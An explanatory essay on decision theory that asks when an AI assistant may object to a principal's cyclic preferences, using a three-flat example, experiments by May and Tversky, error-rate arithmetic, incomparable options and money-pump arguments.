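# Inconsistent preferences as grounds for an AI assistant to object

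## What it means to correct someone on their own terms

An AI assistant's principal is the person it acts for, such as someone who asks it to book a train or write code. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, also counts a company that builds a product on Claude as a principal. The problem of inconsistent preferences can arise with just one principal, and that is the simplest case.

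A common goal for AI assistants is to try to do what the principal wants. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The term describes what the assistant is trying to do, so an intent-aligned assistant can still misread an instruction or lack a fact it needs, just as a human assistant can book the wrong train while trying their best.

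An assistant whose whole job is to serve what its principal wants will sometimes have reason to object to what the principal says. Objecting is easy enough when the principal has a fact wrong. It is much less clear what the assistant may do when the problem, if there is one, is in what the principal wants, because the assistant seems to have no standing to object to the wants it serves.

Inconsistent preferences look like an exception. If a principal's preferences are inconsistent, the assistant can show this using only what the principal has said or chosen. This is an objection on the principal's own terms, meaning one that relies only on the principal's preferences, choices or accepted principles, and not on the assistant's values.

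### Beliefs, means and ends

Suppose the principal wants to rent a flat and falsely believes that a particular one is ten minutes from work, when it is forty. Once the assistant corrects this belief, the principal will probably decide against that flat, but will still want a short commute.

A principal may also choose a poor means to an end. Suppose they want to spend less on travel but plan to buy a ticket every morning, although a monthly pass would cost less. The assistant can again object to the plan without disputing the goal. Most poor plans rest on a false belief about what will work, so the two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart.

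Now suppose the principal wants the cheapest flat and doesn't care how small it is, while the assistant has absorbed the view that people are happier with more room. Nothing the principal has said supports an objection. To object, the assistant would have to question the goal itself, relying on its own idea of a good life.

Developers' guidance to their models follows roughly this division. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to speak up, briefly and respectfully, if a conversation seems to be heading against the user's broader, long-term goals (OpenAI, 2025). They may correct factual errors and suggest other courses of action, but should then respect the user's decision. In one worked example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model restates the scientific consensus and does not argue further. Askell and colleagues separate a principal's immediate desires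 from the final goals behind them. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out the other bugs it notices. If Claude disagrees with the way the user wants the bug fixed, it can voice its concerns, but should then try to do it the user's way.

Objections of this kind depend on a guess about the principal's deeper goals, and that guess may come from someone other than the principal. OpenAI has its models assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. Many people do have those goals, but a model that objects on the basis of them to a user who never mentioned them is relying on the company's assumption about that user. Inconsistency is appealing as grounds for objection because it seems to require no such guess.

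### When preferences fit together

A person prefers one option to another when they rank it higher, all things considered. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a person's preferences usually have to meet two conditions.

The first requirement is transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a preference cycle, which violates transitivity.

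The other is completeness, which requires that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally. Someone with incomplete preferences lacks some of these comparisons, which is different from having comparisons that conflict. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* shows how a careful person could end up with incomplete preferences. An official has to choose between two applicants for a professorship, Smith and Jones, and three advisers have compared them on research, teaching and the ability to attract funding. The first adviser favours Smith on research and funding, the second favours Smith on research and teaching, and the third favours Jones on everything. If the official asks which applicant each adviser prefers overall, Smith wins by two advisers to one. If the official asks instead which applicant most advisers prefer on each merit,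 Jones wins on teaching and funding, so by two merits to one. Both methods seem fair, so the official has no good ground for saying that either applicant is preferred.

Neither requirement concerns the content of the preferences. A principal who wants the smallest, most expensive and most remote flat on the market can meet both, provided the rest of their ranking does too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes expected utility theory, the standard theory built on such requirements, for not specifying which preferences are acceptable. This is an advantage for an assistant that wants to keep its own values out of the matter, because it can check for a cycle without judging what the principal wants.

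### Three flats

The principal asks the assistant to rent one of three flats, A, B or C, and cares equally about cost, commute and size. On cost the order from best to worst is A, B, C. On commute it is B, C, A. On size it is C, A, B. When comparing two flats, the principal takes whichever is better on two of the three criteria, and will also say how much extra rent it would be worth paying to have the preferred flat instead of the other. (Suppose that the rents are far enough apart for sums of this size to leave the order on cost unchanged.)

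| Preference | Better on | Worse on | Would pay, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | cost, size | commute | £40 |
| B over C | cost, commute | size | £25 |
| C over A | commute, size | cost | £60 |

Each of these answers is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle. Asked why they prefer A to B, the principal would give a good reason, which is that A is cheaper and bigger. Their replies to the other two questions are just as good.

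Nurmi gives an example with the same pattern, in which someone ranks three universities on publications, teaching and outside impact. Nurmi attributes the cycle to the fact that the reasons for preferring A to B may differ from the reasons for preferring B to C. Likewise, cost and size favour A over B here, but cost and commute favour B over C. When the reasons change from one comparison to the next, the preferences may not form a single ranking.

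The principal's rule also ignores how far apart the flats rank on each criterion. B beats C by one place on cost and one place on commute, while C beats B by two places on size, but the rule counts each of these as a single win. The other two comparisons work the same way. Each flat comes first once, second once and third once, so a principal who added up places would get a three-way tie.

Careful people can choose like this too. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine two options ranked on twelve equally important dimensions. The chooser knows which option ranks higher on each, but not by how much. If one option is ahead on eleven, it is very tempting to call it better. But with twelve options, even that rule can produce a cycle.

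None of the three flats is best, because whichever one the assistant rents, the principal would rather have had another: C instead of A, B instead of C, and A instead of B. The amounts the principal would pay to switch don't settle the choice either. If each flat were worth a fixed amount to the principal, A would be worth £40 more than B, and B £25 more than C, so A would be worth £65 more than C. But the principal would pay £60 to have C instead of A. With fixed values, the differences around the loop would add up to zero, but these add up to £125.

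This is a problem for any assistant that sees its job as satisfying preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise a widespread view that an AI is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. In the example of the three flats, no choice satisfies the person's preferences as far as possible.

Nor can the assistant stay neutral by keeping quiet. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that if a chooser discards each option as soon as another beats it, the order of the comparisons settles the outcome. Suppose the assistant shows the principal A and C first. C wins. It then brings out B, which beats C, and the principal signs for B. If it starts with B and C, the principal ends up with A. Whichever flat the assistant holds back until last is the one the principal will rent, so an assistant that says nothing about the cycle has in effect picked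 the flat itself, perhaps without meaning to. (The same preferences may also expose the principal to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable in itself, that leaves the person where they began with less money.)

### May's experiment

The flats are invented, but people do answer this way. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect cycles when people judge by many criteria, and that utility theory therefore can't describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations.

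Part of the evidence came from 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. Candidate B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and candidate C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The candidates follow the same pattern as the three flats, with intelligence in place of cost, looks in place of commute and wealth in place of size.

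Seventeen of the 62 students gave cyclic answers, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. May took this as a sign that they were choosing whichever option was better on most of the attributes.

The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Three either-or questions allow eight patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so 62 students tossing coins would produce 15 or 16 cycles on average, close to the 17 observed. But coin-tossers would fall into both cycles about equally often, and the chance that 17 of them would all go the same way is about one in 65,000.

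So the students weren't answering at random. It's harder to say whether they were counting attributes, as May thought. A student might instead answer each question by looking at just one attribute, whichever happens to come to mind. Two of the three attributes always favour the majority answer, so this student would give it two times out of three, and would complete May's cycle 8 times in 27 and the reverse cycle once in 27. Among 62 such students, one would expect about 18 to complete May's cycle and two to complete the reverse, which is not far from what May found. The idea fits the other students less well, since it predicts that about nine would rank the candidates by intelligence, and 21 did. The experiment was also informal, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit note, and the marriage choices were hypothetical.

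Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, report a consensus among later researchers that true cycles are vanishingly rare. But in their own experiment, which used lotteries designed to produce cycles, a cycle was the most common pattern for one set of three. May's result is good evidence that choices based on several criteria can form a cycle in a predictable direction, but weaker evidence that the 17 students would have stood by their answers.

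### Conflicting priorities and inconsistent preferences

The other 45 students ranked the same three candidates consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suppose that the consistent students either let one attribute override the others or weighed advantages on one attribute against drawbacks on another.

All 62 students had conflicting priorities, in the sense that no candidate was best on everything they might care about, but only 17 gave inconsistent answers. Preferences are inconsistent only when the person's overall comparisons, after weighing everything, can't be put into one order. Conflicting priorities sometimes lead to this, but the other 45 students show that they don't have to. For example, someone who wants a flat that is cheap, close to work and large has conflicting priorities. An assistant could fairly tell them that no such flat is on the market,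 but it would be wrong to conclude from this that their preferences are inconsistent.

### Between means and ends

With the three flats, then, the assistant can point out that the principal's three answers form a cycle. The principal has made no mistake about the rents, the journey times or the floor space, and the assistant can notice the cycle without having a view on whether size matters more than cost, or on how people should live. So far this resembles pointing out that a monthly pass is cheaper.

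The resemblance ends when it comes to fixing the inconsistency. At least one of the three preferences has to change. Reversing the preference for A over B gives the order B, C, A, which is how the flats rank on commute. Reversing the preference for B over C gives C, A, B, the ranking on size. Reversing the preference for C over A gives A, B, C, the ranking on cost. Each repair puts a different flat first and has the same result as ranking the flats on one criterion alone. A principal who accepts any of them ends up with a preference they didn't have before.

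How serious this is depends on whether the principal had a settled preference before answering. The principal may already have a fairly settled sense of how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth, and may have counted criteria only to save effort. Counting was then a poor way to apply that sense, and a repair could bring the answers back into line with it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and the principal may not have finished doing so when the assistant asks. In that case a repair gives the principal a new preference, which the assistant helped to form.

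The objection itself may also not be on the principal's own terms. The assistant adds no view about flats, but it applies a rule, transitivity, that the principal never mentioned. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that most people want their choices to be transitive and are disturbed by evidence that they aren't, so the rule would be the principal's own if they are like most people. But Bar-Hillel and Margalit also conclude that transitivity, though a powerful requirement, doesn't always override everything else, and that a person can sometimes think at length about a cycle in their choices and see no reason to be embarrassed.

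Before renting anything, the assistant needs to know whether the cycle is a fault by the principal's own standards. If it is, the assistant also needs to know which of the three preferences should change, and whether the assistant or the principal decides that.

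## Telling a real inconsistency from an apparent one

Someone with consistent preferences can still give answers that form a cycle. They may have misread a question, pictured a different flat from the one the assistant meant, or had no preference and answered only because the assistant asked. An assistant that objects in any of these cases is objecting to an inconsistency that doesn't exist.

### Looking for a loop

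Finding a cycle is the easy part. You can draw each option as a point and each answer as an arrow from the option the principal chose to the one they turned down. With the three flats, the arrows run from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The answers contain a cycle if you can start at an option, follow the arrows, and return to it.

With more options, one way to check for a loop is to find an option that no arrow points to, cross it out along with its arrows, and repeat. If this removes every option, the order of removal is a ranking that fits all the answers. If at some stage every remaining option has an arrow pointing to it, some of them form a loop.

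The number of cycles in a person's preferences is a poor measure of how inconsistent they are. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows why. Suppose there are 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, and someone always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If the exception is that they prefer 0 to 2, their answers contain one cycle of three. If they prefer 0 to 101 instead, there are 100 such cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, changing one answer would produce a perfect ranking.

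### Slips

People get tired and click the wrong button. If a principal ranks the flats A, B, C but answers any pairwise question wrongly 10% of the time, they will sometimes produce a cycle. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A takes two right answers and one wrong one, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The reverse cycle takes two wrong answers and one right one, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Together, they appear in 9% of rounds of three questions. For an error rate of e, the probability of a cycle is e(1 − e), which is 16% when e is 20%.

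False alarms become more common as the number of options grows. Ten flats make 120 sets of three, so a principal who has a consistent ranking but makes errors in 10% of pairwise choices would produce about 11 cycles on average. An assistant that objected to every cycle would spend almost all its time objecting.

Asking again helps a great deal. At a 10% error rate, the chance of the same cycle appearing by accident in two separate rounds is 0.081² + 0.009², or less than 0.7%. How much that should reassure the assistant depends on how common real cycles are. Suppose one principal in 20 has one. Among 1,000 principals, a single round would reveal about 36 of the 50 real cycles, but errors would produce about 86 accidental ones, so most of the cycles the assistant found would be accidental. If it counted only cycles that appeared in both of two rounds, it would have about 27 real ones and 6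 accidental ones.

Error rates like these are realistic. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 people choose, over at least three sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Every session included the same six pairs, twice each, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

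If these departures were independent slips, people with a fixed ranking would produce a cycle in roughly 6 to 16% of rounds. But Keswani and colleagues argue that they aren't just random noise. People wavered more on pairs they found hard, and those who weighed more features also wavered more. Difficulty changes the calculation a little, because someone who ranks the flats A, B, C will usually find A against C the easiest comparison. With a 6% error rate on that comparison and 20% on the other two, the chance of a cycle is 7.6%, and a cycle is about equally likely to run in either direction.

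Repeating a question won't reveal every mistake, either. A principal who is wrong about the rent for flat C will probably still be wrong the second time.

### Five gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's preferences really form cycles by asking them the same questions many times. He used five gambles. Gamble 1 offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a slightly higher chance of winning, down to gamble 5, which offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for gamble 1 to $1.83 for gamble 5.

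Students saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the chances in neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but to take the better chance when the difference was large. Anyone who chooses like this will prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, but also 5 to 1.

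Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test. Eight of them showed signs of this pattern and went on to five weekly sessions, where they chose between each of the ten possible pairs of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had cycles, all in the expected direction. One student chose gamble 1 over 2 in 75% of trials, 2 over 3 in 85%, 3 over 4 in 80% and 4 over 5 in 85%, but chose 5 over 1 in 85%. Another student described the expected rule almost exactly when interviewed afterwards. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

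Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even though the person never has cyclic preferences. They imagine an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two suggested places. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and opposite the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ranking of the three places is consistent on any one day, but it changes with where she teaches. Given the buildings' locations, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

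A stricter test allows for people like her. Suppose someone always has some consistent ranking, though not always the same one, and puts X above Y 90% of the time and Y above Z 90% of the time. Each of these fails 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold, X is above Z. If this person chose X over Z only 70% of the time, they couldn't merely be switching between consistent rankings. In general, writing P for the proportion of times someone makes a choice:

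P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

For the adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she passes.

The student who chose gamble 5 over gamble 1 in 85% of trials breaks the limits. This student chose 1 over 3 in 70% of trials and 3 over 5 in 60%, so should have chosen 1 over 5 in at least 30%, but did so in only 15%. With 20 trials, though, that is the difference between six choices and three, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance could easily explain it. They found that only one of the eight students broke the limits by more than chance would readily allow. When they repeated the experiment with 18 students who were not selected for being prone to cycles, they again found just one.

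*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that later researchers reanalysed four repetitions of the experiment by comparing how well rival explanations predict the data. For about a quarter of the participants, they found strong evidence against switching between consistent rankings. So some people probably do have cyclic preferences, at least over gambles that a psychologist has designed to produce them. But specialists with 20 answers to every question still disagree about how many people do, and an assistant that has asked three questions once each has far less evidence to go on.

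The adviser's case is also a reason not to piece a loop together from choices the principal made weeks apart. The principal may have changed their mind in between, which raises different problems from holding conflicting preferences at one time.

### One name for two options

The adviser's cycle disappears if the day counts as part of the option, because meeting at the coffee shop on a Monday and meeting there on a Friday are then different options. The same can happen with flats. Suppose the agent included a parking space with A when the principal compared it with B, but had let the space to someone else by the time the principal compared A with C. The assistant has used one name for two options. Once it separates them, the cycle becomes a consistent ranking: A with parking, then B, then C, then A without parking.

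The philosopher John Broome gives a harder case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences look like a cycle, but Maurice has a defence. Staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down the Alps to do it. He can say that staying at home instead of going to the Alps and staying at home instead of going to Rome are different options, so his preferences don't form a cycle.

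But anyone can use this defence. The principal choosing a flat could say that C offered against A is a different option from C offered against B, and likewise for the other two flats. There would then be six options, each appearing in only one comparison, so no set of answers could form a loop or violate transitivity.

Broome's solution is to treat two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but somebody has to judge which differences justify a preference. If the assistant judges, its objection depends on its own view of what is worth caring about, so it no longer objects on the principal's own terms. A principal who judges just after hearing about the loop can excuse any inconsistency by claiming that some difference justifies it.

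A reasonable compromise is to accept the principal's distinction if it also shows in their other preferences. If Maurice really minds turning down the Alps, he should prefer that nobody invites him. A principal might say that living in C would be worse after passing up B, because they would keep thinking about B's shorter commute. That difference is real to them if they also try to avoid such regrets in other decisions, for instance by not looking at flats they can't have. It is less convincing if they first think of it when they need to answer a charge of inconsistency.

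### Forced answers

The principal may also have no preference to report. Suppose they are choosing between a small flat in the centre and a large one by the sea, and can't say that either is better. If the two are equally good, any improvement to one should settle the choice. The assistant can test this by asking whether the principal would choose the central flat if its rent fell from £900 to £890. If they would like the discount but still have no preference, the flats weren't equally good.

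Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this the small improvement test. If a small improvement to one option still leaves the two unranked, they are incomparable (Wang's word is "incommensurable"). Wang's main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Learning that he could contribute a little more to the war than he had thought would not have settled his choice.

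Now suppose the assistant insists on an answer every time. The principal prefers the central flat at £890 to the same flat at £900. They shrug when asked to choose between the seaside flat and the central one at £890, and say the seaside. They shrug again when later asked about the seaside flat and the central one at £900, and say the central one. These answers form a cycle, although the principal's only preference is for paying less. If they toss a coin for each of the last two questions, their answers will form a cycle one time in four.

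Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a more general result in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They imagine a fully rational person who judges options on two scales. When neither option is better on both scales and she has to choose, she averages the scales, using weights that vary a little from question to question. An observer who assumes that she has a single scale would think she makes random errors.

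The size of these apparent errors depends on how much the scales disagree. If one flat scores four points higher than another on space and four points lower on location, the differences (+4 and −4) are eight points apart, and her answers will vary a lot. If it scores four points higher on both, both differences are +4 and her answers won't vary at all. This fits Keswani and colleagues' finding that participants were less consistent when the features favored different options. The finding doesn't prove this explanation, because people also make ordinary mistakes more often on hard questions.

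In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, an assistant that is certain what a person wants, and believes that she makes errors, never does best by leaving the decision to her. Forcing her to choose between options she can't compare would thus give the assistant a reason to overrule her when she has made no mistake, because it would take a missing preference for an error. Benavoli and colleagues add that developers usually collect preferences for training language models this way, by having people pick the better of two answers with no option to say that they can't compare them.

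Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise can't detect incomparable options. An agent that gives every option a single score must either treat two options as equal or rank one above the other. It could instead list all the options that no other option beats on every count, but that list mixes incomparable options with equal ones, and even with options that anyone could easily rank. Wang notes that the argument doesn't carry over directly to large language models, which can at least say that a choice is hard. A language model can also ask the principal about the £10 discount.

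A minority of philosophers think that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and that people facing a hard choice just don't know which of these is true. An assistant doesn't have to settle this to decide whether to mention a loop. A forced answer is a guess whether the principal has no preference or can't tell what it is, and a loop made of such guesses doesn't justify an objection.

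### A question left out

An assistant can choose its questions so that it never sees a cycle. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, recommend a method that Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2022. After each answer, the assistant infers every preference that follows by transitivity and never asks about it. If a principal has said that they prefer A to B and B to C, the assistant records that they prefer A to C without asking. *Vote Elicitation*, a paper on how to question voters about their rankings, likewise defines a type of questioning policy that omits any question whose answer could complete a cycle.

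Rodemann and colleagues defend the method by arguing that people generally accept transitivity and violate it because they lose track of their answers, so an AI that copied the violations would be copying a mistake. The arithmetic supports them when the principal has a real ranking. Suppose the principal who ranks the flats A, B, C answers wrongly 10% of the time, and the assistant asks about A and B, then B and C. It will skip the question about A and C if both answers are right (81% of the time) or both are wrong (1%). The answer it infers is therefore correct 81 times out of 82, while asking would get the correct answer only 9 times out of 10.

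For a principal with a real cycle, the same method hides the problem. If the assistant never asked about A and C, the principal would end up with A, although they would have paid £60 a month more for C. Leaving out a different pair would give them a different flat, so the order of the questions determines the outcome, just as the order of showing the flats did. This time the assistant has also reversed one of the principal's preferences without telling them.

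The method therefore works well if the principal has a ranking, but it can't show whether they do. An assistant that uses it to save time should record which comparisons the principal made and which it filled in itself. Before acting, it should ask the principal about any filled-in comparison that affects the outcome.

### Before saying anything

Some of the checks take none of the principal's time, so the assistant should start with those. It can check whether the loop affects the decision. If the principal prefers a fourth flat, D, to each of the other three, their circular ranking of A, B and C makes no difference. The assistant can also check whether the principal gave the answers at about the same time, and whether the flats, rents and terms being compared stayed the same throughout.

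If the loop remains, the assistant should ask the questions again in a different order, with other questions in between. Tversky mixed in other questions so that people wouldn't just repeat remembered answers, and so did Keswani and colleagues. This time the assistant should accept "I can't choose between them" as an answer, and then offer a small discount on one of the flats. It shouldn't mention the loop yet, because a principal who knows about it may make their answers consistent to please the assistant.

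Then the assistant should ask for reasons. A principal who says "no idea, I just picked one" has probably made a slip or had no preference. One who says each time that the flat they chose is better on two of the three criteria is following a rule that produces the loop. Their reasons may also reveal something the assistant left out of its description, such as the parking space.

All this is worth a few minutes for a year's lease, but not for a choice between sandwiches, where the assistant can let the matter go. Suppose the principal gives the same three answers the next day, for the same reasons, and would still pay £60 a month more to have C instead of A. People don't usually offer that much when they are indifferent, so the assistant has good grounds for telling the principal that their preferences are circular.

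## How a preference cycle can be exploited, and what that proves

Suppose the principal has signed for flat A, and the same letting agent manages flats A, B and C. The agent learns that the principal would pay £60 a month to have C instead of A, £25 to have B instead of C, and £40 to have A instead of B. The agent offers the three swaps in that order, each for £5 less than the principal would pay.

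| Swap | Most the principal would pay, per month | Agent's fee, per month | Extra rent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | £60 | £55 | £55 |
| C for B | £25 | £20 | £75 |
| B for A | £40 | £35 | £110 |

The principal gladly accepted every offer and now rents their original flat for £110 a month more. Fees closer to the limits would bring the loss to almost £125 a month. The agent can now offer C again.

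This kind of exploitation is called a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955 and credited Norman Dalkey. In their example, Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but assistant to full. In the passage that Levy (2014) quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, the head of department charges Mr S. $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move from associate to full, then stops him on his way out to offer him the assistant professorship again.

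Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, separates two claims about such cases: that an exploiter can take money from anyone with a preference cycle, and that this shows the cycle to be irrational. An assistant could use both. The principal may not care about transitivity, an abstract rule, but any tenant can see that it's bad to pay £110 more for the same flat.

### Seeing the trades coming

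So far the agent has known something that the principal didn't. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, losing money to someone better informed doesn't show that someone is irrational. So a fair test has to let the principal know about all the offers in advance.

Suppose the agent announces the three swaps and their fees, and adds that the first refusal will end the offers. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, uses the term "foresight response" for the idea that the principal will see where the swaps lead and refuse the first one. Working backwards from the last offer gives a slightly different answer. If the principal reached the third offer, they would accept it, because A is worth £40 more to them than B and the fee is only £35. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A after £110 in fees, while refusing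 it means keeping C after £55 in fees. The principal prefers the latter, so they would refuse the second offer. They would still accept the first, because it gets them C for £55 and C is worth £60 more to them than A.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump. Two years later he found a version with a persistent exploiter, which foresight doesn't stop. In this version, the letting agent announces that there will be exactly three offers, and that after a refusal the next offer will be the same.

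The principal will accept the last swap offered, since it leads to a flat they prefer and no more offers will follow. At the second offer, they are therefore choosing between one more swap and two. They will accept, because the extra swap takes them one step further round the loop, to a flat they prefer even with the fee. At the first offer, accepting leads to all three swaps and A at £110 extra, while refusing leads to two swaps and B at £75 extra. They accept, because A costs only £35 more and they would pay £40 to have it instead of B. The principal therefore makes all three swaps, knowing from the start where they lead.

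This reasoning has a weak point. To decide about the first offer, the principal has to predict what they would do after refusing it. But if refusing would be a mistake, it isn't obvious why they should expect to choose well afterwards. Rabinowicz replies that in such a short series of offers, the principal could treat one lapse as an accident. Dougherty objects that some people already have little faith in their own judgement, and one lapse may be enough to make them doubt their later choices.

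Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem with a simpler pump. In the case of the flats, the agent would make these offers, and accepting any of them would end the matter:

1. The principal can keep A for £30 a month more.
2. If they refuse, they can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If they refuse that too, they can swap A for C at no charge.

A principal who refuses every offer keeps A at the original rent. But at the third offer they would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first is then a choice between B and A at £30 extra. A is worth £40 more to them than B, so they pay the £30 to keep a flat they already had.

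This pump works even if the principal would lose all trust in their own judgement after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer is not a mistake. The principal then reaches the second offer still trusting their judgement. If refusing that offer were not a mistake either, they would reach the third offer still trusting their judgement, and take C. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer would be a mistake, and they would take B instead. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, which they like less than A at £30 extra, so refusing it is a mistake, which contradicts the supposition.

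Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series of offers that can make someone pay more than a million dollars to keep what they have. This works only if the person keeps preferring A to B, B to C and C to A whenever the preferred option costs one cent more, however expensive both have become. No tenant has preferences like that. The principal would pay the £40, £25 and £60 out of an ordinary budget, and the preferences behind those sums would change long before the money ran out.

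Dougherty's own money pump doesn't need the person to predict anything. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however many pints of each she has. For a small fee each time, she can swap each pint for a pint of the flavour she prefers to it. Each swap leaves her better off by her own preferences, whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. Dougherty concedes that this works only for goods that a person can own in quantity, and only if Jones's decision about one swap doesn't influence her decisions about the others. It wouldn't work on a tenant choosing between flats, for example, because the tenant wants only one.

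### Whether earlier offers count

All the arguments that work backwards assume that the principal's choice at each offer depends only on what they can still get. When the persistent agent makes the last offer, the principal compares B at £75 extra with A at £110 extra and picks A, ignoring that they had A at the original rent two swaps earlier. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and in *Money-Pump Arguments* he takes it for granted until a late section, where he answers philosophers who reject it.

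Some people would not ignore that fact. The principal might say, "I had this flat for £110 less, and I'm not paying that now." For them, paying £110 extra for A is worse if they have already given up a cheaper A, and they may like that outcome less than B. Gustafsson, much like Broome in Maurice's case, counts only differences that it is rational to care about, and he argues that this isn't one of them. For an assistant, this answer has the same drawback as before, and plenty of people do care about being exploited. If the principal shows the same dislike elsewhere, their own views give an assistant no grounds for telling them to ignore it.

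A principal can also avoid being exploited by making a plan and keeping to it. Making the plan isn't enough, because a principal could consider the whole series of swaps and decide to stop at B, then accept the third offer because they prefer A even with the fee. The philosopher Edward McClennen described a "resolute" person who avoids this. As Rabinowicz explains, a resolute person picks an acceptable outcome from all those within reach, and the commitment changes how they rank the options along the way. Once they have decided on B, they would rather stay in B when the agent offers them A.

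Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute person can avoid the pump, as long as they find at least one outcome acceptable. But he doesn't think rationality requires people to be resolute. Keeping to a plan takes self-control over time, which some people have more of than others. Someone who lacks it can still choose rationally at each moment, given what they expect to do next.

A principal with an assistant doesn't need so much self-control. In the pump that begins with the £30 offer, the principal pays because they expect to move to B otherwise. If they can tell the assistant to refuse all three offers, and trust it to do so, they can keep A at the original rent and have no reason to pay. The agent then gets nothing, even though the principal's preferences, including the one for C over A, haven't changed.

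### From exploitable to irrational

The pumps make a strong case that an exploiter can take money from someone with cyclic preferences who looks ahead and considers only what they can still get. Rabinowicz doubts that this makes the cycle irrational. He imagines a couple who share their money but trade separately. The wife ranks Y first, X second and Z last, but her husband prefers Z to Y. An exploiter who charges for every swap can move the wife from X to Y, the husband from Y to Z, and the wife from Z back to X. The couple then have X again but less money, although neither of them has cyclic preferences or has chosen badly. Rabinowicz thinks one person at different times can be rather like this couple, making decisions that are each rational at the time but lead to a bad result overall.

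The comparison is limited because the couple lose money by disagreeing, whereas the principal holds all three preferences about the flats at once and expects to keep holding them. Rabinowicz's other argument, that we should judge a preference by the reasons for it as well as by what it leads to, fits the flats better. The principal has a good reason for each preference, and the risk of meeting a clever letting agent may not outweigh those reasons.

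Gustafsson takes the opposite view. He argues that the principal's first payment may be sensible given what they expect to do later, but that they expect to do it only because their preferences are cyclic, so the fault is in the preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint paper. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) acknowledge in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that anyone who infers irrationality from exploitability has many objections to answer.

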